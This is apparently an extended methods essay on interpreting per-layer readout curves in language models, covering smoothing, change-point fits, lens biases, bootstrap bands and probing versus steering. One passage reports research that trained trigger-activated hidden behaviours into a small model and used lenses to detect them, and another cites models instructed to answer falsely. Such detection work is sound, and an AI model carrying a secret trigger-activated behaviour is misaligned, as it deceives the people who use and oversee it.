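Each layer of a transformer has its own weights, so a 32-layer model applies 32 different rules, whereas a numerical solver applies the same rule at every step. Standard training also includes no term that makes neighbouring layers do similar things. On the view that a transformer works in distinct stages, the solver is therefore a poor comparison, and a readout should stay level until some layer performs the relevant computation.

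Attention can easily produce sudden changes. Each attention module contains several *heads* that work in parallel, and one head can deliver an answer in a single layer. Suppose that in the prompt about plasma, a head in layer 15 copies the earlier "plasma" to the last position. The state there contains no information about which word to repeat until layer 15, so a faithful readout is flat for 14 layers, jumps once, and stays flat for the remaining 18.

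The second-difference smoother turns this jump into a slope. With λ = 10, the fitted curve is 10% of the way up at layer 12 and reaches 90% at layer 17. Its steepest single-layer rise is about a fifth of the true jump. Someone reading the fitted curve would conclude that the model's answer forms gradually over five layers. A smaller λ makes the rise steeper but leaves more sampling error in the flat stretches, because the same λ applies to both. To measure how often trained models contain such jumps, a researcher needs a method that can return one.

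### Penalising jumps instead of bends

The most direct method is to fix the number of jumps and find the flat segments that fit the curve with the smallest squared error. A 32-layer curve has 31 places for one jump and 4,495 ways to place three, so a computer can try them all. Bleakley and Vert (2011), in *The group fused Lasso for multiple change-point detection*, note that dynamic programming finds the best segmentation in time that grows with the square of the curve's length. This becomes impractical for genomic data with 100,000 points or more, but it is practical for a 32-layer curve.

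The *fused lasso*, which engineers call total variation denoising, penalises the total height of the jumps instead of their number:

½ Σ [y(ℓ) − f(ℓ)]² + λ Σ |f(ℓ+1) − f(ℓ)|

Fast algorithms can find the minimum even for very long curves. A rise of 0.39 in one layer has the same penalty as ten rises of 0.039. If the differences were squared, the ten small rises would have a tenth of the single rise's penalty, so the fit would favour slopes over jumps.

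Absolute values also make most of the fitted differences exactly zero, which squares do not. To see why, take only two layers, whose raw values differ by D > 0, and let d be the difference between their fitted values. The best fit moves both values towards each other by the same amount, so the misfit is (D − d)²/4. Adding λ|d| and minimising gives

d = D − 2λ if D > 2λ, and d = 0 otherwise

With the squared penalty λd², the answer is d = D / (1 + 4λ), which is zero only if D is. For D = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the absolute penalty gives 0 and the squared penalty gives 0.071. They differ because the squared penalty is almost flat near zero, so shrinking a small d further barely reduces the penalty but still adds to the misfit. The absolute penalty has slope λ all the way down to zero, so the reduction in penalty can outweigh the added misfit until d reaches zero.

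For longer curves, *On Change Point Detection Using the Fused Lasso Method* (Rojas and Wahlberg, 2014) describes the solution using a running sum of fitted minus raw values, starting from the first point. The sum must stay between −λ and λ, and the fit can jump only where the sum touches either limit. As λ grows, neighbouring segments merge and jumps disappear, but the remaining jumps stay in place and no new ones appear. A researcher can therefore lower λ from a high value and see the jumps appear one by one.

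### Shrinkage

Suppose that a probe's accuracy is 52% in the first 14 layers and 91% in the last 18, with no noise. The fused lasso puts the jump of 0.39 in the right place but makes it too small, because the penalty falls when the two levels move together. By Rojas and Wahlberg's formula, the lower level rises by λ divided by the length of its segment, and the upper level falls by λ divided by the length of its own. With λ = 0.5, the jump shrinks by

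0.5 (1/14 + 1/18) = 0.036 + 0.028 ≈ 0.06

The fitted levels are 55.6% and 88.2%, so the jump is about 0.33. Without the ½ in front of the misfit, the same λ would shrink the jump half as much. Keeping the jump's location but replacing each fitted level with the average of the raw values in its segment corrects the shrinkage. Rojas and Wahlberg call the result the "polished" estimate.

The shift for a segment in the middle of the curve depends on its neighbours. If the curve rises into a segment of n layers and falls after it, the level drops by 2λ/n. If the curve rises at both ends of the segment, the two effects cancel. Narrow bumps therefore shrink most. With λ = 0.5, the fused lasso removes a bump two layers wide and 0.39 high, but removing the lasting jump of the same height takes a λ of about 3.1. Refitting cannot restore a bump that the fit has removed. The exhaustive search does not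 shrink levels, which makes it the better choice for a single curve of this length.

### One set of jumps for many curves

Researchers usually have more than one curve, such as the same readout for hundreds of prompts. The *group fused lasso* fits them together. Let y(ℓ) and f(ℓ) now be lists with one entry per curve, and minimise

½ Σ ‖y(ℓ) − f(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ ‖f(ℓ+1) − f(ℓ)‖ / d(ℓ)

The bars denote the length of a list (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and d(ℓ) is a weight for each possible jump position. The length has a sharp corner only where every entry is zero, so between two layers either all curves stay flat or all can jump, each by its own amount. Degras (2020), in *Sparse Group Fused Lasso for Model Segmentation*, contrasts this with separate absolute-value penalties for each curve, which typically produce jumps that only a few curves share.

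Most theory in this field asks what happens as a curve gets longer. Bleakley and Vert instead fix the length and add curves, because a genetic test has a set number of probes while the number of patients can grow. Their setting suits language models, which have a fixed number of layers and an unlimited supply of prompts. They prove that if all curves share one jump and the noise is independent, the weights

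d(ℓ) = √( n / (ℓ(n − ℓ)) )

where n is the number of positions, locate the jump exactly with a probability that approaches one as curves are added, however strong the noise. With equal weights, the method can place a jump near either end too close to the middle, and adding curves only makes the wrong answer more certain. For a 32-layer model and a jump between the last two layers, their formula implies that equal weights fail once the standard deviation of the noise exceeds about a quarter of the typical jump. The weights matter in practice, because the first and last layers are where the linear models of Sarfati and colleagues and of Kayal and Dashti fitted worst.

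The proof does not cover the case of several jumps, for which Bleakley and Vert have a conjecture and simulations. In the simulations, the method found nine jumps more reliably as the number of curves rose to 500. The proof also assumes independent noise, which is a strong assumption because running the same prompts through every layer correlates the errors.

### Penalising changes of slope

A readout may also climb steadily between two layers and stay level elsewhere. *Trend filtering* handles this shape by applying the absolute penalty to second differences:

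½ Σ [y(ℓ) − f(ℓ)]² + λ Σ |f(ℓ+1) − 2f(ℓ) + f(ℓ−1)|

This is the previous section's smoother with absolute values in place of squares, apart from the ½. The fit consists of straight lines that meet at a few kinks, and the first upward kink is a natural candidate for the *onset layer*, where the readout begins to rise. A sudden jump is awkward for trend filtering because it needs two kinks in consecutive layers.

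The exact zeros depend on the sharp corner in the absolute value, so approximations that round it off can lose them. Yoshizawa (2026), in *A Generalized Ridge Regression and Convolutional LASSO*, demonstrates this on five years of daily NVIDIA share prices. The exact trend filter found three changes of slope in 1,259 trading days. Yoshizawa then replaced the absolute value near zero with a smooth polynomial, which allows a much faster algorithm, and tried three widths for the rounded part. The fitted prices stayed within 3.5% to 6.5% of the exact fit, but almost all the second differences were now slightly different from zero, so Yoshizawa needed a rule for deciding which ones counted as change points. One standard rule found 34, 24 and 15 change points as the rounded part got narrower, and another found none at any width, although the two rules agreed on the exact fit.

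The experiment measures disagreement with the exact fit, not error, because the true change points of a share price are unknown. Still, a fit can follow a curve closely and be useless for locating its changes. Degras warns that general-purpose optimisation software typically returns solutions in which every position is a change point. With a few dozen layers, exact methods are fast enough for researchers to avoid both problems.

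### How precisely a method can locate a jump

Truong, Oudre and Vayatis (2018), in *Selective review of offline change point detection methods*, explain that the usual guarantees concern a jump's relative position along the curve. As measurements become denser, the error shrinks as a fraction of the curve's length, but the error in the index generally does not go to zero. Researchers studying layers often need the index itself, for example to tell whether a change happens at layer 15 or layer 16.

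For the fused lasso, Rojas and Wahlberg state that exact recovery is impossible even with unlimited data. They prove that approximate recovery works if rises and falls alternate, and fails if two successive jumps go in the same direction. The shrinkage formula explains the failure. Between a rise and a fall, the shift in the level moves the running sum from one limit to the other. Between two rises there is no shift, so the sum starts and ends at the same limit, and noise keeps pushing it into that limit, which can add a false jump each time. In their simulations, the method recovered a curve with levels 1, 2 and 1 to within reasonable precision, but made a detection error in the middle segment when the levels were 1, 2 and 3. We would expect the same staircase shape when a probe's accuracy improves in two stages.

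Lin, Sharpnack and colleagues (2016), in *Approximate Recovery in Changepoint Problems, from ℓ2 Estimation Error Rates*, prove a more general result: any fit with a small enough squared error has a jump near every true jump. A simplified version of the argument takes a few lines. Suppose the true curve jumps by H and is flat for r layers on either side, while the fit is constant over all 2r of these layers. The best the constant can do is lie halfway between the two levels, missing by H/2 at each layer, for a total squared error of rH²/2. If the squared error of the fit over the whole curve is E, then

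r ≤ 2E / H²

With 32 layers and a typical error of 0.04 per layer, E is about 0.051. A jump of 0.39 gives r ≤ 0.67, so the fit must include a jump at exactly the right layer. For a jump of 0.10, the bound is ten layers, so a small overall error does little to locate the change. The result also doesn't rule out extra jumps, because a fit can include them and still have a small error. Lin and colleagues add a filtering step that removes estimated jumps far from any true one.

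### Why an average of steps looks gradual

Different prompts may switch at different layers. Suppose the readout for prompt i has the value a before layer τ(i) and a + h from that layer on. The mean over prompts is then

m(ℓ) = a + h × (share of prompts with τ(i) ≤ ℓ)

The mean curve shows how the switching layers are distributed, but not how abruptly any prompt switches. If the switching layers follow a bell curve around layer 16 with a standard deviation of three layers, the mean takes about eight layers to climb from 10% to 90% of its full height. The curve is a smooth S even though no prompt changes gradually, and adding prompts makes it smoother.

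Fitting all the curves jointly does not solve this. Bleakley and Vert show that when the jump's position varies from curve to curve, the weighted group fused lasso still selects a position within the true range. But one position cannot represent prompts that switch at layers 11, 16 and 21.

A histogram of single-prompt readouts at the midpoint of the S is more informative than their mean because it distinguishes abrupt switches from gradual rises. If every prompt switches abruptly, half the values are at the lower level, half are at the upper one, and none are in between. If all prompts rise gradually together, the values cluster around the middle. The readout must allow intermediate values, as log-odds do, because a probe's yes-or-no answer for a single prompt can only change in steps.

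### Aligning curves before averaging

In functional data analysis, *registration* means moving curves into alignment before averaging them. The simplest kind shifts each curve so that a chosen landmark falls at the same place. With an estimated switching layer τ̂(i) as the landmark, the aligned average is

m*(u) = average over prompts of z(i, τ̂(i) + u)

where z(i, ℓ) is the readout for prompt i at layer ℓ and u counts layers from the switch. If the prompts switch abruptly and the landmarks are accurate, m* jumps at u = 0. If the prompts change over eight layers, m* does too. Registration thus separates the timing of the change, which the distribution of τ̂ describes, from its abruptness. Other kinds of registration stretch the curves as well as shifting them. Zeng and Wang's conversion to relative depth is a simple example, with one stretch for each model, but it leaves differences between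 prompts untouched.

Using each curve's own steepest rise as the landmark for alignment produces some rise at u = 0 in the average, whatever the curves look like. A safer design finds the switching layer with one readout and averages a different readout around it.

### Steps or ramps in neurons

Neuroscientists have argued over the same question for a decade. In their experiments, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and reports their direction with an eye movement. The average firing rates of neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), taken over many trials, ramp up or down as the decision forms. Many researchers interpreted the ramp as the gradual accumulation of evidence.

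Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, proposed that the ramp in average firing rate came from averaging over trials. They fitted two models to the individual trials of 40 neurons. In one, the firing rate drifts noisily until it reaches an upper bound, and in the other, it jumps once, up or down, at a random time. The stepping model fitted better for 31 of the 40 neurons. When they aligned the trials to the inferred steps, the average showed a sharp change between two nearly constant rates instead of a ramp. They acknowledged that this result alone did not rule out ramping, and based their conclusion on the statistical comparison of the models.

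Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"*, replied that the comparison was unfair. The stepping model could place its change anywhere in the trial, while the ramping model had to begin at a fixed time, although the monkeys probably used only part of each trial to decide. Shadlen and colleagues also cited experiments in which the monkey responds as soon as it is ready. If the neurons stepped at the end of the decision, aligning trials to that moment should reveal the steps, but on slow trials the firing rates moved away from neutral earlier. In another task, which presented the evidence as a sequence of shapes, the rates changed by graded amounts after each shape.

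Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, then tested the statistical comparison on ramping neurons simulated from Latimer and colleagues' own model. It classified all but one correctly. When they added a constant ten spikes per second to the same simulated rates, the comparison strongly favoured stepping. The ramping model had a ceiling but no floor, so a falling rate had to keep falling towards zero, and a few late spikes counted heavily against the model. Real LIP neurons do fire late in such trials. The comparison could therefore favour stepping even if the neurons ramped, because the ramping model was badly specified.

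Further model comparisons did not settle the matter. *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* gave the stepping and ramping models a more realistic description of random spiking and still found that more neurons fitted stepping. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* applied a similar test to dopamine signals and found that about half of the trials fitted each model. Its other evidence favoured ramps.

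Better recordings were more decisive. LIP neurons that respond to the same part of the visual field are scattered, which had prevented researchers from recording many of them at once, as *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* explains. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* reports such recordings, which let researchers follow a single decision without averaging over trials. The journal's assessment called its evidence for gradual, noisy accumulation convincing. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports simultaneous recordings from LIP and the superior colliculus, a second area involved in eye movements. The two areas had similar trial averages but different dynamics on single trials. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (So, Zylberberg and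 Shadlen, 2026) still describes accumulation to a bound as the usual account of these decisions, though two of the three researchers are among the original critics of stepping.

Someone studying a language model has the kind of data that neuroscientists lacked, because a lens readout for a single prompt is exact apart from rounding. The obvious first step is to plot individual curves before averaging them. A formal comparison of smooth and stepped models becomes useful when there are too many curves to inspect, or when each curve is an estimate, such as a probe's accuracy on one type of question. The two models should then be equally flexible in their timing and levels. The researcher should also simulate curves of both kinds, including some that depart slightly from the assumed models, and check that the comparison identifies them correctly.

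## The case for improving the readout and leaving the curve alone

Smoothers and step fits make different assumptions about the true curve, but both replace measured values with fitted ones. On the third view, there is usually no good reason to do this. A model's state at layer 20, for example, is exact and can be read directly. If the curve is jagged, then the model changes abruptly, the lens distorts the state, or the curve represents too few prompts. If the model changes abruptly, smoothing removes something real. If the lens distorts the state, averaging in neighbouring values does not correct the distortion, because those values come through similar lenses and have errors of their own.

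Smoothing helps when there are too few prompts, but adding prompts is better. When errors are independent across layers, going from 400 test prompts to about 2,700 cuts the variance as much as the second-difference smoother with λ = 10 does in the middle of the curve, and it adds no bias. Adding prompts works just as well when errors are shared across layers, because a larger sample shrinks the shared part too. For most readouts, each extra prompt requires one forward pass. The case for adding prompts is weaker where they are scarce, for instance when an expert must label each one.

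### One set of states, three curves

Gurnee and colleagues applied three lenses to the same states while a model worked out the colour of a planet that the prompt did not name. They read 25 evenly spaced layers and labelled each by its percentage depth. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below 58%, and "Mars" and "red" above that. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% onwards. Someone who plots the rank of "red" to find when the model reaches its answer will get an earlier onset layer from the tuned lens than from the other two, even though the model's computation was the same.

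The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but in 2023 Belrose and colleagues reported that it failed to produce plausible predictions for several other open models, including GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction at more than half the layers was often the input token. Even where its predictions were plausible, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others. Belrose and colleagues point out that a curve with this bias cannot be read as a belief that the model revises in response to evidence. Anyone who knows the bias can predict which tokens will gain probability in later layers, but a rational forecaster's revisions are unpredictable.

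One suggested cause is a handful of coordinates with very large variance, spread unevenly across layers. In Pythia-12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the variation between states from then on. A logit-lens curve could jump at such a layer even if the model's prediction had barely changed.

The tuned lens greatly reduces the bias, but it introduces a different error because it is trained to match the model's final output. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains this error in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). A lens fitted by regression learns what usually follows from a state that contains "Mars", including conclusions that only later layers compute. A derivative measures how the output would change if the state contained very slightly more of "Mars", and a change that small does not trigger the later computation.

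The tuned lens has another problem in roughly the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues found that its advantage over the logit lens there comes almost entirely from the offset c(ℓ), which is the same for every prompt. The early part of a tuned-lens curve can therefore look smooth and accurate while containing almost no information about the prompt.

For a systematic comparison, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six kinds of prompt that require an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. They scored each lens on how high it ranked that concept at its best layer. The Jacobian lens won on all six, though only narrowly on two. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on two of them, where the next token was a full stop or a line break. They also measured how closely each lens matched the model's own next-token probabilities, and here the order was nearly reversed:

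| Lens | Planet prompt | Finding the intermediate concept | Matching the model's next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Fragments, then "Mars", "red" | Second | Second at most layers |
| Tuned | "red" from 38% of depth | Worst | Best |
| Jacobian | "color", "Mars", "red" | Best | Worst at most layers |

Both rankings can be right because the lenses have different targets. According to Barez and colleagues, the logit and tuned lenses mainly estimate the next token, while the Jacobian lens describes how a state influences the model's outputs. The lenses therefore have different f(ℓ) in the error equation, so a researcher has to decide what the curve should measure before asking which lens measures it best.

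A better lens can also find concepts that smoothing across nearby layers would not recover. The Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in early layers, possibly because errors build up as it is calculated backwards through the network. *U-Space* (2026) describes a variant, the R-lens, that changes the backward calculation to limit these errors. In a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the R-lens picks up "basketball" at the word "Jordan" at layer 4, and the Jacobian lens does so at layer 20. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens ranks it below 1,000th. Smoothing the Jacobian lens's curve would not have recovered "Italy", because the lens misses it at the surrounding layers too.

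### What the Jacobian lens averages over

The Jacobian lens has its own way of choosing what to show, which follows from the average in its definition. Yan and colleagues measured how much each pair of positions (t, t′) contributes to that average by its energy:

E(t, t′) = ‖∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)‖²

In Qwen3-8B, a small fraction of the pairs had most of the energy, and the energy became more concentrated in later layers. The high-energy pairs fell into two groups. In one, t′ was at or near t, so the state mostly contributed to predicting the next token or two. The other involved a few special positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones. Although the lens is defined as an average over all future positions, it mainly reflects these two groups.

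Yan and colleagues then rebuilt the lens from only the highest-energy pairs, using the same 200 text samples. They scored it by counting the combinations of layer and position where a required intermediate concept was among the top ten words. The average score rose from 18.7 with all pairs to 22.1 with the top 20%, and fell to 16.5 with the top 1%. So the readout depends on how the lens weights position pairs, even with the same model and fitting text. They also tried to isolate the longer-range concepts by dropping the pairs with t′ = t, but this lowered the score to 15.0, so the two groups are hard to separate.

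The same paper's proof that the average Jacobian is the best linear approximation requires Gaussian states. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that real states are far from Gaussian, with a few extremely large values. They add that an average of Jacobians need not behave like any of the Jacobians in it. Their alternative is an exact formula for what survives the averaging. Take a direction v of length one in the state at some layer, and let J be the lens matrix for that layer. Then

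‖J v‖ = a(v) ρ_τ(v) ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the effect of a small push along v on the final states at later positions. The factor ρ_τ(v), between 0 and 1, is the proportion of the effect that remains after averaging over those positions within one context, and ρ_c(v) is the proportion of that remainder left after averaging over contexts. A direction registers strongly only if its effect is large, steady from token to token, and similar in different texts.

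Suppose the average covers 64 later positions. An effect that stays constant over all of them keeps its full weight. An effect that starts equally large but halves with every token counts only about a thirty-second as much, because its average size a(v) is small. An effect that keeps its size but changes sign at every token has the same a(v) as the constant effect, but it cancels out, so ρ_τ(v) is zero. Ostrow and colleagues compare the lens to a low-pass filter, which keeps slow variation and removes fast variation. The lens is therefore a kind of smoother, over token positions rather than layers. It gives more weight to content like the topic of a document than to content like the type of the current word. In open models, they confirmed that the leading directions of the lens scored higher than random directions on all three factors.

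This selectivity is a form of lens bias. If a concept's effect on later text is consistent across contexts at layer 20 but varies with context at layer 21, its Jacobian-lens curve can drop between those layers even though the state still contains the concept. Fitting the lens on more text doesn't remove this bias, because it brings the lens closer to the true average, which itself leaves the concept out.

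### A contrary result on GPT-2

An independent tester compared the Jacobian and logit lenses on GPT-2 and got much worse results with the Jacobian lens. The main measure was how highly each lens ranked the model's own top choice for the next token at each layer, over 60 held-out prompts. In GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), the Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers. In GPT-2 medium (355 million), it did worse at 22 of 23 layers and practically tied at the other.

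This doesn't contradict the original paper, since Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens worst at matching the next token. A second measure is harder to dismiss because it covers tokens up to five places ahead, which should favour a lens that averages over later positions. At layer 9 of the small model, the Jacobian lens gave these tokens probabilities thousands of times lower than the logit lens did. In the medium model, the gap widened from the first of the five places to the last. A lens that lists what a state tends to make a model say on average need not predict a particular text well, but these results are still evidence against it on small models.

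Too little fitting data probably does not explain the result. The tester first fitted the lens on 30 sequences, while the original used about 1,000. Refitting it on 150 brought almost no improvement. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found that, in a vision-language model from the Qwen family, a lens fitted on 100 prompts gave nearly the same pattern of similarities between layers as one fitted on 1,000.

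The choice of positions mattered much more. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports that the reference implementation skips the first 16 positions of each text because their states are atypical. In GPT-2 small, the average rank in the early layers was 8,320 with no positions skipped, 1,937 with 16 skipped and 408 with 32 skipped. Even 408 was far worse than the logit lens's ranks, which were all 43 or better in the main comparison.

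One variant of the Jacobian lens, in which the tester kept only the largest 1% of the matrix entries, beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top-ranked token was always one of the same nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries came largely from two of GPT-2's known outlier coordinates. Common tokens often rank near the top of the model's own predictions, so a lens can get a good rank by listing them without using any information from the state.

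Token frequency also made the logit lens look better than it was. Both lenses add the same fixed vector before decoding, and the scores this vector gives to tokens correlate at 0.66 with the logarithm of their frequency. Removing the vector worsened the logit lens's rank at the first layer from 43 to 910, and the Jacobian lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. The order of the two lenses did not change at any layer, but a curve that starts at rank 43 gives a very different impression of the early layers from one that starts at 910. A researcher can catch this problem by reading the decoded words and counting how many different ones appear.

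The test covered only two small models from a family on which the logit lens does unusually well, and it did not include unspoken intermediate concepts. Nanda and two collaborators looked for such concepts in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6, using a lens fitted on 25 sequences. They reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and misspelled words but not those on poetry and arithmetic. Nanda thinks experimental error or the weaker model could explain the failures. There is therefore a good case for using the Jacobian lens to find some intermediate concepts in large models, but a poor case for using it for next-token curves in models of any size.

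### Putting an interval on each layer

With the lens chosen, the remaining error comes from the sample of prompts, and resampling shows how large it is. Suppose that a researcher has N prompts with a whole curve z(i, ℓ) for each, and plots their mean m(ℓ). The *bootstrap* draws N prompts from this set at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and averages their curves to get a new mean m*(ℓ). After a few thousand repetitions, the standard deviation of m*(ℓ) at each layer is an estimate of the standard error s(ℓ). A 95% interval for a single layer is then

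m(ℓ) ± 1.96 s(ℓ)

Each draw must take a prompt's entire curve, because drawing separately at each layer would destroy the correlation between layers. *Analysing kinematic data from recreational runners using functional data analysis* (2024) similarly resamples whole runners instead of single moments of their stride. If several prompts come from one template, each draw should take all of that template's prompts together.

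Resampling only the test prompts leaves out the error from training a probe, so the researcher also has to redraw the training prompts and refit the probe. The Jacobian lens is easier to resample because fitting it produces one matrix per text sequence, and a resampled lens is just a new average of those stored matrices.

The intervals for single layers form a *pointwise band*, and each is correct 95% of the time. With 32 layers and independent errors, however, they would all be correct at once with probability 0.95³², or only 19%. Someone who scans the curve and picks out its most striking dip is using all 32 intervals and needs a *simultaneous band*, which contains the entire true curve 95% of the time. To get one, compute for every resample its largest standardised deviation,

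max over ℓ of |m*(ℓ) − m(ℓ)| / s(ℓ)

and use the 95th percentile of these values in place of 1.96.

The new multiplier depends on how closely the layers' errors are related. If the errors all moved together, the intervals would all be right or wrong at once, and 1.96 would be enough. With 32 independent layers, the multiplier would be about 3.16. The usual shortcut, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate equally among the layers and gives nearly that number whatever the correlation. *A Pairwise Differencing Distribution Regression Approach for Network Models* (2026) notes that the resulting band is needlessly wide when the estimates are highly correlated, as those for neighbouring layers tend to be. In an economic application, *A Uniform Confidence Band for the Marginal Treatment Effect Function* (2025) obtained a multiplier of about 3.03 for a whole curve. A bootstrap band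 can also be too narrow to keep its stated error rate, as *Fast and Fair Simultaneous Confidence Bands for Functional Parameters* (2019) found in simulations.

Take a probe that is right about 80% of the time on 400 test prompts, so that s(ℓ) is two percentage points. The pointwise interval is about ±4 points, and the simultaneous band could be as wide as ±6. A four-point drop from layer 14 to layer 15 would then look like noise. But the bands describe the height of the curve, and the drop is a difference between two layers tested on the same prompts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is

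√(2² + 2² − 2 × 0.9 × 2 × 2) ≈ 0.9 points

The drop is about four and a half standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance even for the largest of 31 such differences. The researcher should therefore compute the difference within each resample and calculate the interval from those differences. The same method works for an onset layer if the researcher applies the onset rule to every resampled curve and records the spread of the resulting layers. Neither calculation assumes a particular shape for the curve.

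### Errors that more prompts do not remove

The main objection to this view is that an interval surrounds f(ℓ) + b(ℓ) instead of f(ℓ), because it shows only how much the plotted value would vary from one sample of prompts to another. Suppose a lens finds a concept in 60% of prompts and a faithful readout would find it in 65%. With 400 prompts, the interval runs from about 55% to 65% and just about reaches the correct value. With 10,000, it runs from 59% to 61% and excludes the correct value, so adding prompts makes the researcher more confident of a wrong answer.

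These errors also don't cancel between layers. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained hidden behaviours into a small Qwen model, such as mentioning whales in its answers after a secret trigger. They then used lenses to decode how the training had changed the weights at each layer, and checked how high a word naming the behaviour ranked. Compared with the logit lens, the Jacobian lens improved the word's median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings. But when they combined the lists from all layers, the Jacobian lens rarely improved the rank, because it had raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers and combining the lists reinforced that error. This is further evidence against using smoothing to correct lens bias.

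A better lens did help in the same experiments. The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, sorts states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each, and gives little or negative weight to clusters whose readouts are incoherent. It ranked the target word higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings. But its weights come from labelled tasks in which the researchers already know the intermediate step, such as which organ pumps blood. This calibration is only possible where people are confident about what the model must be computing, and it may not carry over to other cases.

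Subtracting a control can remove some biases from a readout. *Silent Dissent* (2026) studies whether models that give in to a majority still represent their original premise. It counts how often the relevant name appears among a lens's top 100 tokens and subtracts the same count for a control name. This removes any tendency of the lens to favour both names equally, but a bias towards one particular name remains. The study also fixes the range of layers in advance, so that nobody can pick the layers that happen to give the desired result.

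For prompts like the planet prompt, more data would make the disagreement between the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens clearer without resolving it. With enough of these prompts, each lens would give a narrow interval for the layer at which the answer appears, and the two intervals would not overlap.

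## The case for trusting interventions over readouts

The lenses give different results for where a model reaches the answer "red". On the fourth view, only interventions can settle such questions, because even a readout without noise or bias shows that a state contains information, not that the rest of the model uses it.

Suppose layers 21 to 32 of a 32-layer model are replaced with different ones. Probe accuracy at each layer up to 20 stays the same, because it depends only on states that the first 20 layers produce. But changing the state at layer 10 now affects the output differently, because the change passes through different later layers. Two models can therefore have identical probe curves over their first 20 layers and different causal profiles, so no smoother, step fit or larger sample can recover the profile from the curve. The same goes for the logit lens if the unembedding is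 unchanged. The tuned and Jacobian lenses do depend on the later layers, but only through averages over many prompts.

The most common intervention in this literature is *steering*, which adds a vector to the state:

h(ℓ) ← h(ℓ) + α v(ℓ)

The direction v(ℓ) usually runs from the average state of prompts without some property to the average state of prompts with it, and α sets the strength. Let M be a measure of the output, such as the log-odds of an answer, and let g(ℓ) be its gradient, the list of changes in M per unit of change in each number of the state. For a small push,

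change in M ≈ α g(ℓ) · v(ℓ)

A probe's accuracy depends on how far apart the two groups of states are relative to their scatter. It doesn't depend on the gradient g(ℓ), which comes from the later layers. If v(ℓ) is orthogonal to g(ℓ), a probe can be perfectly accurate even though a small push along v(ℓ) has almost no effect.

### Information that a model carries but does not use

Some trained models come close to this extreme. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained a linear probe at each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. Every probe was more than 93% accurate, but steering at the early layers did not change the probability of the target word. The accuracy curve is smooth and precise, yet it doesn't show where steering will work. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a similar contrast between two image-and-text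 models with informative probes. Changing the state along a single direction had a selective effect in Chameleon-7B, but in the part of BAGEL that handles understanding, neither a single direction nor a set of 16 had one.

The gap also exists within a single layer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions falsely and studied a probe for truth at layer 20. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by the sensitivity of the model's answer to them. The two top-16 lists shared only two features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%,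 and removing random features flipped 1%. When the features were chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other, the difference narrowed, with 12.2% flipped by the shared features and 8.5% by the probe-only ones. The probe-only features therefore had some effect on the answers, but a high weight in the probe was a poor guide to how much.

A probe may also detect something that merely correlates with the property of interest. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech.

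### Emotion in three multimodal models

For a curve over depth, the comparison between layers matters most. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared probing with steering across layers in three models that take text, audio and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, they trained emotion probes on audio or images, tested them on text, and averaged the accuracies at each layer. They then steered each of the 28 layers separately, using a push 12% as long as the state, and a separate classifier scored the emotion in the generated text. Average probe accuracy was highest at layer 27, while steering worked best at layer 20.

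| Model | Layers | Best for probing | Best for steering | Correlation of the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

Wang and colleagues decided in advance to count the curves as dissociated if their correlation was below 0.30 or their peaks were at least five layers apart. All three models met the second criterion and none met the first. In Qwen, the probe had already reached 95% of its best accuracy by layer 20, so the seven-layer gap depends on a small rise in accuracy after that. Still, following the usual practice of steering at the probe's peak would have meant choosing layer 27. This is the last layer, since the numbering starts at 0, and only the output step follows it.

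The paper's best-known number is a 26-fold gap in how much steering raised the classifier's probability of joy:

| Layers steered | Increase in joy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 |
| 18 | 0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 |
| 27 | 0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 |

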